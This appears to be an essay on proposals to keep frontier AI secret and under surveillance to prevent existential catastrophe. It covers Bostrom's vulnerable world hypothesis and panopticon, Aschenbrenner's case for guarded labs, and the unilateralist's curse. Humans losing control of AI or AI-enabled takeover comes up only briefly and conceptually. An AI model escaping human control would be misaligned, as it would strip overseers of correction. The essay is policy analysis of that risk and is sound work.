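# Secrecy and surveillance of frontier AI in the name of existential risk: the case for them and their dangers

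## What is being proposed, and what the terms mean

Secrecy and surveillance are among the proposed ways to prevent advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from killing or permanently disempowering humanity. Under these proposals, companies or governments would build the most powerful systems in closed laboratories, cut researchers off from outside contact, track the specialised chips on which AI runs or, in the most extreme case, watch whole populations for anyone attempting something forbidden. If a technology could end humanity, measures that a free society would reject for an ordinary danger look justified. But whoever runs the secret laboratory or the monitoring system holds unusual power, uses it largely out of public view, and may not give it up.

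Some leaders in the AI industry share the fear behind the proposals. In May 2023 the chief executives of three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a long paper on the political and technical upheaval that very rapid AI progress might bring, cites the statement and a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Just over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that humans would lose control of future AI, resulting in extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. These opinions are weak evidence of the true size of the risk, because the event has no precedent, but they help explain why people consider measures that would otherwise sound absurd. The same paper also lists the danger of a takeover by humans who control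 superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

### Existential catastrophe and lock-in

People who fear extinction and people who fear tyranny both justifiably appeal to the idea of existential risk. The usual starting point is a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) called a risk existential if the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

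The second half of that sentence matters here because it includes a humanity that survives but permanently loses most of its prospects. Bostrom described political routes to that end. In one of them, a fundamentalist movement comes to dominate the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to make its government impossible to overthrow. He thought a stalled civilisation of this sort much less likely than sudden extinction. He was more worried by a repressive world regime that a small group might set up if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. He wrote that scenarios of that type appeared to have "substantial probability", though he gave no figure. Such a regime would be an existential catastrophe because it would be permanent. Bostrom did not count a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually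 recover.

Later writers still counted tyranny as a possible existential catastrophe. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorted existential catastrophes by the kind of future humanity gets stuck with: a world without people, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation stands but has little or no value. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveyed the competing definitions and treated a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime as a case that a good definition must cover. She added that even people who doubt that early extinction would be so terrible (some ethical theories give little weight to lives that never begin) would probably still count a totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

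The strongest supporters of a halt to dangerous AI development also see political danger in it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for the world to build the capacity for such a halt. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to end in extinction. Barnett and Scher list authoritarian lock-in as a core risk alongside loss of control, misuse and war, and they rate the danger of a bad lock-in as "Mid" even under the plan they favour. They rate both lock-in and loss of control as "High" for a US government project that races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. These ratings are their own judgement and aren't based on measurement.

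Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to change for a very long time. Authoritarian lock-in is the lock-in of rule by a person or group that no one else can remove or correct. The definition includes "practically" because, as Greaves points out, an observer just after a global takeover could not be certain that it would last, so if only the eventual loss makes an event an existential catastrophe, nobody could yet confidently call the takeover one. This uncertainty is less of a problem for decisions, because people can still judge in advance that a certain kind of takeover would probably be permanent, and act to make it less likely.

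A regime that a revolution could overthrow, but almost certainly won't, is a harder case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that humanity under such a regime would arguably have kept its potential but lost most of its expected value, which is the average value of its possible futures, weighted by their probability. Any real surveillance state would probably be very hard, but not impossible, to overthrow. A definition that required change to be impossible would therefore exclude the outcome that critics of surveillance fear.

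### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each model consists of a very long list of numbers, called model weights, which a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, the developer's computers process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the weights little by little to improve the outputs.

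Training a frontier model takes compute, the processing power supplied by specialised chips in data centres. Barnett and Scher estimate that a frontier training run needs many thousands of advanced chips, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the computation used in notable runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Few firms can afford this, which is the main reason only a handful of developers work at the frontier. The scale is also why governments could hope to monitor them. Thousands of chips need a large building with cooling equipment and a heavy power supply, which all leave traces in satellite images, purchase records and the electricity grid.

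That visibility may not last for any given level of ability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach the same performance by roughly a factor of three each year. If the trend held, a model that required 27,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in three years. The strongest new systems would still require conspicuous buildings, but older ones would become steadily easier to reproduce unnoticed.

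A finished model's weights are computer files. Whoever copies them has the model without paying for the training, and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice. Theft would also get around any vetting of customers, such as Anthropic's verification programme. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, sells a single underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.2 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, for organisations that pass the programme. Some developers, including DeepSeek in China, publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal them.

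By November 2026 the best AI systems did a good deal of expert work, though unevenly. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but found it poor at software engineering. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). OpenAI lets only approved security customers use it.

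### Four things to keep secret

Arguments about "secrecy" in AI often run together four things that a company or a government might hide.

Weights and methods are the closest to an ordinary trade secret, like the recipe for a soft drink. Methods are what Barnett and Scher call algorithmic secrets, the techniques and insights that can make AI significantly more capable. A company can protect weights by keeping them on guarded machines and watching for large transfers of data, but a good idea about training may fit into a short conversation. Proposals to protect methods therefore quickly become proposals to limit whom the people who know them may meet and where they may go afterwards.

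Publishing research findings can create an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined as a risk that arises from spreading true information. The danger may lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or in a general idea that a competent team can develop, such as using fission to make a bomb. For example, Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a mousepox virus that killed every infected mouse, and soon published the work openly. Calling the finding an information hazard does not settle whether they should have published it, since Bostrom set aside how such harms compare with the benefits of knowledge. He also warned that clumsy suppression tends to backfire, as when *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

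Capabilities are what a model can do, and incidents are what has gone wrong with it. If an airline kept its near misses secret, other airlines would go on making the same mistakes. AI developers can learn about a model's capabilities and incidents before outsiders do, because companies use new models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all.

The rules of oversight can also be secret: which tests a government applies to a model, what result counts as a failure, and what happens when a model fails. For comparison, a traveller on a no-fly list who cannot find out the criteria for being listed has no way to show that officials made a mistake.

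A developer can keep one of these secret without keeping the rest secret. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos could find security flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, but withheld the model, saying it was too dangerous to release, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*. Barnett and Scher discuss a stranger arrangement, in which rival states slow each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from getting the technology, yet weak enough for each government to see the others' progress.

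### Four things to watch

The most familiar form of surveillance is watching the laboratories, much as a health inspector checks a restaurant kitchen. The inspection may be strict, but the business knows it is being inspected. Some of this already happens. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google pointed to pre-release testing with the US government when it launched the model.

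A government that monitors chips and data centres is tracking equipment, much as a vehicle registry does, though most people own none of the equipment involved. It would want to know who owns large numbers of advanced chips, where the chips are and perhaps what they are used for.

In a more personal form of surveillance, a state could monitor what AI scientists study, whom they write to and when they travel, much as many banks record their traders' phone calls. A halt on AI development might call for some of this monitoring, since Barnett and Scher list restrictions on certain kinds of research among the possible ways to enforce one.

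Watching the whole population means collecting information on everybody to find the few who are doing something dangerous. Number-plate cameras do this on a small scale by logging every passing car, though nearly all the drivers are of no interest to the police. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares the number-plate readers of Flock Safety, a private US company, with Sfera, a facial-recognition system in Moscow, and the IJOP, a police data platform in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. Flock's network consists of separate deployments, whereas state authorities control Sfera and the IJOP much more tightly, and fewer institutions could block their misuse. Surveillance helps a ruler find dissidents, but it might also help a democracy catch people who are planning a biological attack or a coup.

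Each item on either list needs its own argument. The risk of theft is a good reason to guard a model's weights, but not to conceal that the model misbehaved in a test. Chips are countable and sit in large buildings, so a register of them could work without anyone reading private messages. However, adopting one measure creates some pressure to adopt the next. A state that wants to contain dangerous methods will be tempted to watch the people who know them, and if powerful AI comes to need far fewer chips, a register of large data centres will miss more of it. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that pressure is a reason to prepare for wider surveillance or a reason not to start.

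### The main positions

Bostrom argues that civilisation may need the ability to monitor everyone, because some future invention could let small groups cause mass destruction (his "vulnerable world hypothesis"). A narrower proposal would move frontier AI into secret laboratories and isolate the researchers from the outside world. Barnett and Scher favour an international halt to frontier AI development, which states would enforce by monitoring chips and restricting some research.

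Some critics expect powers of this kind to become permanent authoritarian rule. Others object that secrecy is unsafe because it can hide failures that outside researchers need to see. A third group accepts limited oversight of AI developers, through a system designed so that each party learns only what it legitimately needs and no party can operate it alone.

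## Bostrom's case for monitoring whole populations

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom set out the most developed argument for being able to monitor everyone on Earth. He wrote about technology in general and mentioned AI mostly in passing.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he credits to luck rather than careful policy.

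Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example of a lucky draw. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

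In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard tries to keep the idea secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why. If the government closes every physics department, the dismissed physicists wonder why, and some guess correctly. Confiscating materials also fails, because broken glass lies everywhere and some people hide their batteries. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what would happen destroy many cities. The survivors live without glass or electricity, among informers and police raids, and the authorities may immediately execute anyone they find with forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

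Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. First, states can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes, which is why murder persists in well-run countries. Second, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary so widely that, while many people pursue money or status, a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

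Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50% in world economic output lasting over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. That is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. World output fell by about 15% at most in the Great Depression, far short of the economic threshold.

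Bostrom deliberately set this bar below existential catastrophe. He reasoned that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent occasional region-wide destruction. The lower bar makes the hypothesis easier to believe but also limits what follows from it, since humanity could recover from losing 15% of its people but not, by definition, from a permanent tyranny.

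### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts black balls by how they would lead to disaster. In a Type-1 vulnerability, destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it, as with easy nukes. The danger depends on both how easy the destruction is and how much damage each act does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a germ that kills billions in that time, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

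In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can cause devastation and have a strong incentive to do so. Cold War stability rested partly on missile submarines. Neither side expected to be able to destroy the other's submarines in a surprise attack, so whoever struck first would face retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each government would have feared that the other was about to strike and would have had a reason to strike first, even if neither wanted a war.

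Type-2b covers cases in which a great many people each do a small amount of harm. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one, so that ordinary driving, farming and industry heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. Each driver has a reason to keep driving, even though none could cause devastation alone.

Type-0 covers accidental devastation. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but further calculations correctly indicated that it wouldn't. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 6 they had predicted. If the atmosphere had been flammable and they had made a similar mistake in 1945, life on Earth would have ended.

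Bostrom classes a case as Type-0 only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even without a rival. If they see a risk but proceed because a rival might otherwise get there first, he classes it as Type-2a. This distinction matters in his discussion of AI.

### Why lesser measures fall short

Secrecy fails in the easy-nukes story because any one of the many people who know the secret could publish it, and the more people know, the more likely it is that somebody will. If 100 people know the secret and each independently has a 1% chance of publishing it, there is about a 63% chance that it gets out. With 500 people, the chance is over 99%. Some will publish on principle. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland revealed hydrogen-bomb secrets in a magazine because he thought secrecy helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual. Even perfect secrecy wouldn't stop someone else from making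 the same discovery independently.

Restricting materials works when the ingredients are rare, as plutonium is, but not when households already have them. The threat of prison deters people who care about their own future, but members of the apocalyptic residual would accept the punishment, so catching every culprit afterwards would not prevent the attacks.

Bostrom also rejects a complete halt to invention, which he thinks is unrealistic and would be so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he favours slowing the most dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This gives the world more time, but it doesn't solve the problem if destruction remains easier than defence.

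An alternative to surveillance is "moral enhancement", which means deliberately improving people's moral motives. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu defend it in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), arguing that human moral psychology hasn't kept up with human technology. Like Bostrom, they start from the danger of putting very powerful tools in the hands of people with ordinary human motives. But Bostrom doubts that better motives could contain a Type-1 technology, and suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

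That figure is low because the number of destructive people a black ball would require is so uncertain. It might take thousands, each of whom destroys a city, or it might take one. Suppose that every power of ten in the possible range is equally likely. Halving a number moves it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten, so halving the residual removes about 5% of the risk if the range covers six powers of ten, and about 10% if it covers three. Bostrom allows that making people in general slightly more benevolent might still help indirectly, because they would be more willing to support stronger institutions.

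Bostrom concludes that a general defence needs both policing that can stop almost any individual from committing a forbidden act and global governance that can do the same with states. Some dangers would require both. If a single person could release a germ that kills billions, surveillance in 190 countries would be useless against someone living in another country that had none. Bostrom writes that a state which then refused to monitor its citizens, even because its constitution protected their privacy, would be "a delinquent member of the international community". He adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, a single superpower strong enough to impose a scheme on everybody else would be enough.

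### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the AI passes the feed to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit.

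People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts, and software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers what else a government could do with the system.

Bostrom calculated that monitoring the entire world would take less than 1% of world economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. He gives no breakdown of equipment and staff costs for this hypothetical future price. He thought the system would plausibly pay for itself at that price, because less crime would mean less spending on police, courts and prisons.

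Reliability would be harder to achieve. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from an attack, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. If 8,000 people each made an attempt and the system stopped 99.9% of them, eight would succeed. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but not eight releases of a germ that kills billions. Making the software more sensitive would catch more attackers but also raise more false alarms. Even if it flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 each day, officers would have some 80,000 false alarms to review.

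Bostrom also mentions a cruder policy of imprisoning anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

### Building it before the emergency

Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears, because states are slow to act. Humanity spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms during the Cold War, and governments had achieved only limited disarmament after decades in which all sides accepted that the danger was real.

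Some discoveries would also leave no time to build a monitoring system in response. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction, but a reliable worldwide system would take many years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building one in advance and using it very little until an emergency.

A later government could switch on the surveillance system for its own purposes. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", and he concedes that whoever builds the system takes on that risk even if they don't intend anyone to use it. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such an architecture of surveillance would be difficult to dismantle. He suggests structured transparency as a possible safeguard, under which several independent parties must all agree before the system can operate.

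Bostrom also argues that building a surveillance system early might make tyranny less likely. Governments that panicked after an attack might hastily build one with few protections, and a careful project begun in calm times could pre-empt it. This would work only if the careful project's safeguards survived the panic. The hasty project would also have to be fairly likely, because if no black ball ever appeared, the world would have risked turnkey totalitarianism for nothing. Bostrom notes that a system with democratic safeguards might inspire other governments to build systems without them. He adds that even a net increase in the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting in return for protection against Type-1 threats.

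### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He argues that the possibility that it is true gives us a pro tanto reason (one that other considerations may outweigh) to strengthen surveillance and global governance. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

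Bostrom doesn't say whether this reason for surveillance outweighs the reasons against it. He says he will write "almost nothing about the potential downsides" because people already know them well, and he covers them in about a paragraph. He writes there that despots could protect themselves from rebellion, citizens might become guarded and conventional, and a world government in the grip of a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better one. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in certain biological laboratories and a rule that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that not everybody can buy a machine that does it.

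Critics who read this as a recommendation of mass surveillance can point out that Bostrom published in a policy journal and opened with a list of policy implications. There he wrote that a civilisation able to deal with any easy means of mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". These critics also expect the public to remember the freedom tags and forget the qualifications. Defenders reply that the sentence describes what one kind of invention would require, and that Bostrom expressly leaves the overall judgement open.

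The defenders are right about the wording. But a pro tanto reason has to be weighed against opposing reasons, and policymakers who read many pages on the benefits of surveillance and a paragraph on its costs have little to help them do that.

### Objections

The economist Robin Hanson made a related complaint about a 2018 draft of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government should also look for unfamiliar dangers. He also doubted that small groups are becoming more destructive. Many people in the technology industry believed this, he wrote, but he had yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, germs, computer hacking or any other means of harm.

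Hanson cited the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend. Sandberg found that an index of weapons' lethality rose ever more steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

The lack of a trend is more reassuring about gradual change than about sudden discoveries. In the easy-nukes scenario, the danger depends on one surprising fact of physics, which earlier data on weapons would not have revealed. Still, the missing trend is some evidence that the hypothesis is less probable than many people assume, and under Bostrom's rule, a less probable hypothesis gives a weaker reason for surveillance.

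The scientist Michael Nielsen thinks that a discovery of this sort is likely to come eventually. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), he uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for instructions that are simple and cheap to follow and would allow an ordinary person or small group to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. But the Hiroshima bomb would have sounded impossible to anyone who had never heard of nuclear weapons, because it destroyed a city by bringing together two inert lumps, each small enough for one person to carry.

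Nielsen admits that his view rests on intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists find such recipes easier to believe in than economists do, because their training gives them a better sense of what may be hidden in the physical world. If he is right, well-informed people will keep giving very different estimates of the probability on which Bostrom's case depends.

Whether a recipe is ruinous also depends on what else people have invented. Nielsen gives the example of a germ that would be deadly to one population but harmless to another with enough immunity. This gives some support to an argument that faster progress would be safer than more surveillance. Cheap vaccines and better masks could protect people against a biological black ball without anyone wearing a tag, and a society that invents quickly in many directions is more likely to have the right defence when it needs one.

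Defences are difficult to deploy. An attacker has to release a germ only once, but defenders have to get vaccines or masks to nearly everybody, so a society that discovered the germ and the defence in the same year could still suffer the disaster. Nielsen also thinks some recipes might defeat every plausible defence, in which case the only protection would be to prevent their discovery.

A government with enough surveillance to prevent a catastrophe may still choose not to prevent it. Bostrom writes that effective global governance makes the solution to a dangerous arms race "trivial", since the governing institution can forbid states to use the weapons. But many governments subsidise fossil fuels, even though they could stop without any new powers. The word "effective" assumes an institution that is willing as well as able to solve the problem, and critics doubt that anyone knows how to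 build one.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, fears that surveillance could produce more of the people it is supposed to catch. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. Her later experiences lead her to despise humanity and invite aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. If so, more surveillance could gradually lead to totalitarianism, which would embitter more people and make the original danger worse.

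A novel is weak evidence that repression turns people towards mass murder. Ćirković also draws on scholarship about totalitarian ideology, but he has no measurement of how many people repression affects in this way. The effect would have to be large to matter much, because if halving the residual lowers Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling it should raise the risk by a similarly small amount.

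Ćirković also objects to the image of the urn, because it makes invention look like blind chance. He would rather look into the urn first, by mapping which technologies lead to which others, and then leave the black balls where they are. He compares this to the knowledge of a good car mechanic, who doesn't know every part in detail but knows what each group of parts does and which groups tend to fail. He expects the reply that the space of possible technologies is too complex to map, and answers that people have often done what experts had called impossible. However, a map detailed enough to warn governments about a black ball might also show other people where to find it. He offers the map as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, and accepts that something like the panopticon could be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

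### Which AI dangers the argument covers

Bostrom's case for monitoring everyone depends mainly on Type-1 technologies, but his footnote on superintelligence describes a race, which he classes as Type-2a. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival who will take greater risks. As with a nuclear first strike, the danger comes from a few powerful actors who have a reason to act recklessly.

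Bostrom is unsure that domestic surveillance would help at all with dangers of this type. It might make arms treaties easier to verify. But the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that controlled their populations well enough to tax them, conscript them and feed them propaganda. Without reliable ways to settle international disputes, he thinks it equally plausible that more surveillance would make things worse. Making everyone wear a freedom tag would do little to stop two governments that had both decided to race. Inspecting the handful of organisations that can train frontier models would address that problem more directly.

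Superintelligence could also be a Type-0 danger, if developers would build it even without rivals because they mistakenly believed it was safe. Better testing might help in that case, but monitoring the public again wouldn't, because the people causing the disaster would have official approval.

The clearest candidate for a Type-1 vulnerability is a cheap, widely available model that lets an ordinary person do what used to take a team of experts, such as designing a lethal virus. Nielsen thinks superintelligence may enable small groups to do catastrophic harm sooner. He stresses that even a perfectly obedient system would be dangerous in the hands of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to obtain weapons capable of killing nearly all humans.

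Even then, a model creates a Type-1 vulnerability only if it removes the last serious obstacle. An attacker with a virus design still needs equipment, materials and laboratory skill. While any of these remains scarce, governments can monitor suppliers and laboratories, as Bostrom himself suggests, without monitoring everyone else.

Where the model runs also matters. If it runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can refuse dangerous requests and cut off suspicious customers, but it loses both controls once somebody publishes the weights. Better methods also keep making existing abilities cheaper to reproduce, so a danger that begins as a race among developers could become a Type-1 danger several years later.

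This is where Bostrom's argument applies best to AI, but the delay also makes a less drastic remedy possible. He points out that a biological black ball might at first require special equipment and expertise, so screening the few people who had them could give society several years to prepare other defences. Similarly, if governments stopped AI developers from releasing dangerous weights, they would have less reason to watch the rest of the population during that time. But they would gain little if a thief copied the weights or a former employee took the methods elsewhere, which is why some people want to move frontier AI into guarded laboratories and isolate the staff.

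## The case for secret laboratories and isolated researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known argument for guarded AI laboratories in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he self-published in June 2024. He thought AI as capable as a human researcher could arrive by 2027 and superintelligence would soon follow. He expected spies to steal both unless the United States started protecting AI laboratories like weapons programmes. He has since started a hedge fund, which Fortune (2025) put at $1.5 billion, so he now has a financial interest in people believing his forecasts.

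### From a stolen file to lost time

In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner worries that someone might steal the weights of a future model that could do AI research itself, and not much about the theft of OpenAI's GPT-4. A thief could run many copies of the future model and have them build a better one, which could build a better one still. A country that was far behind on the day of the theft could soon catch up.

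Methods need protection even earlier, because laboratories are developing them now. Aschenbrenner assumed that methods become about three times as efficient each year, and he guessed that US export controls on advanced chips made computing about three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories. On those figures, stealing a year's worth of new methods would cancel out the controls, and stealing three years' worth would be as useful as about 30 times as many chips.

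A long lead matters for safety because it gives a developer time to stop. If a new model behaved strangely in tests, a developer that was a year or two ahead could spend six months finding out why, but one that was only a month or two ahead would have to carry on or let a rival overtake it. Espionage can shorten a lead, so people who fear extinction have a reason to care about it even if they don't mind which country wins.

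Aschenbrenner doesn't expect companies to solve the problem alone. He argues that a laboratory slowed by 10% because of strict security would lose ground to its American competitors, even though the country would be better off with slightly slower progress than with secrets that leaked at once. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, has since written that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. It may also be impossible to keep weights from a determined state without government help, according to a finding by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025).

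In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner forecasts that the US government will take charge by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge their work more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. He presents this mainly as a prediction, but he also calls it the only sane option.

His historical example is from 1940, when Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, a possible material for reactors. In Germany, Walther Bothe got a similar measurement wrong and had no published result to check it against, and the German project turned to heavy water instead. Some historians doubt that the error was decisive, because German officials also thought that pure graphite would cost too much. Fermi also had to hide only a single result for a few years, whereas an AI laboratory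 would have to protect a stream of new ideas.

The argument is weakest in assuming that a longer lead makes AI safer. That is true only if whoever has the lead uses it to slow down. Aschenbrenner expects competing companies to race ahead regardless, which is partly why he wants a government project. But he admits he isn't confident that the government would handle these decisions competently.

### Why one publisher is enough

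Research can also get out through well-meaning people. A cheaper way to train AI would help reckless developers as much as careful ones, so even a true and useful finding can be what Bostrom calls an information hazard. In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why such findings tend to get out even if most of the people who know them would rather keep them secret, a problem they called the unilateralist's curse.

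Suppose that several laboratories make the same discovery and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory judges this in good faith but has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If n laboratories decide independently and each has a probability p of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which here is 41% for five laboratories and 88% for twenty. This can happen without any laboratory being malicious or unusually careless. The laboratory most optimistic about publishing decides for everyone, and it is also the most likely to be wrong.

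The same formula supports restricting information inside a laboratory. Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people across the industry had access to the most important secrets, but that probably only dozens at a given laboratory needed the details of any one breakthrough. If each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking, a secret known to 2,000 people would have an 86% chance of getting out, compared with about 5% for a secret known to 50.

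These figures assume that people decide independently, but researchers talk to each other. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that they compare their reasons and defer to the group, for instance by voting. They can do this without a guarded site. A rule of secrecy can also produce the opposite mistake. If any one of twenty reviewers can block a paper, the most nervous reviewer can keep harmless or useful findings hidden.

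### How safety became a reason for closing AI research

In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned in an email to other founders that sharing everything could help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build unsafe AI. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as the technology got closer, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought openness was useful for recruiting in the meantime. OpenAI published the email in 2024, when Elon Musk, another co-founder, was suing it for abandoning its original mission.

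In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. It feared that its ideas might speed up dangerous AI, and it wanted its researchers to think freely without first asking whether each idea was safe to publish. The institute had no product to sell, so commercial motives don't explain the policy. In 2020 it said it was moving away from much of this research because progress had been too slow. Outsiders had seen too little of the work to judge it themselves.

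OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, saying people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages, and then the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some critics considered the warning a publicity stunt, while defenders thought withholding the model was useful practice for handling more dangerous ones. Two young researchers had released their own model of the same size in August, so the delay couldn't have lasted much longer.

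By 2023 OpenAI was giving both safety and business reasons for secrecy. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

In 2026 developers restricted access to some finished models too, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Criminals could use the software flaws that these models find, so the safety reason is credible. But restricted access also makes it harder for competitors to copy a model's answers, and calling a product too dangerous for the public is good advertising.

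Governments also have mixed motives. In October 2026 China proposed export limits on the weights and source code of its most advanced models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the limits would help keep AI under human control. The same proposal covered 12 solar technologies, which don't raise that concern, so China probably also wanted to protect its industry.

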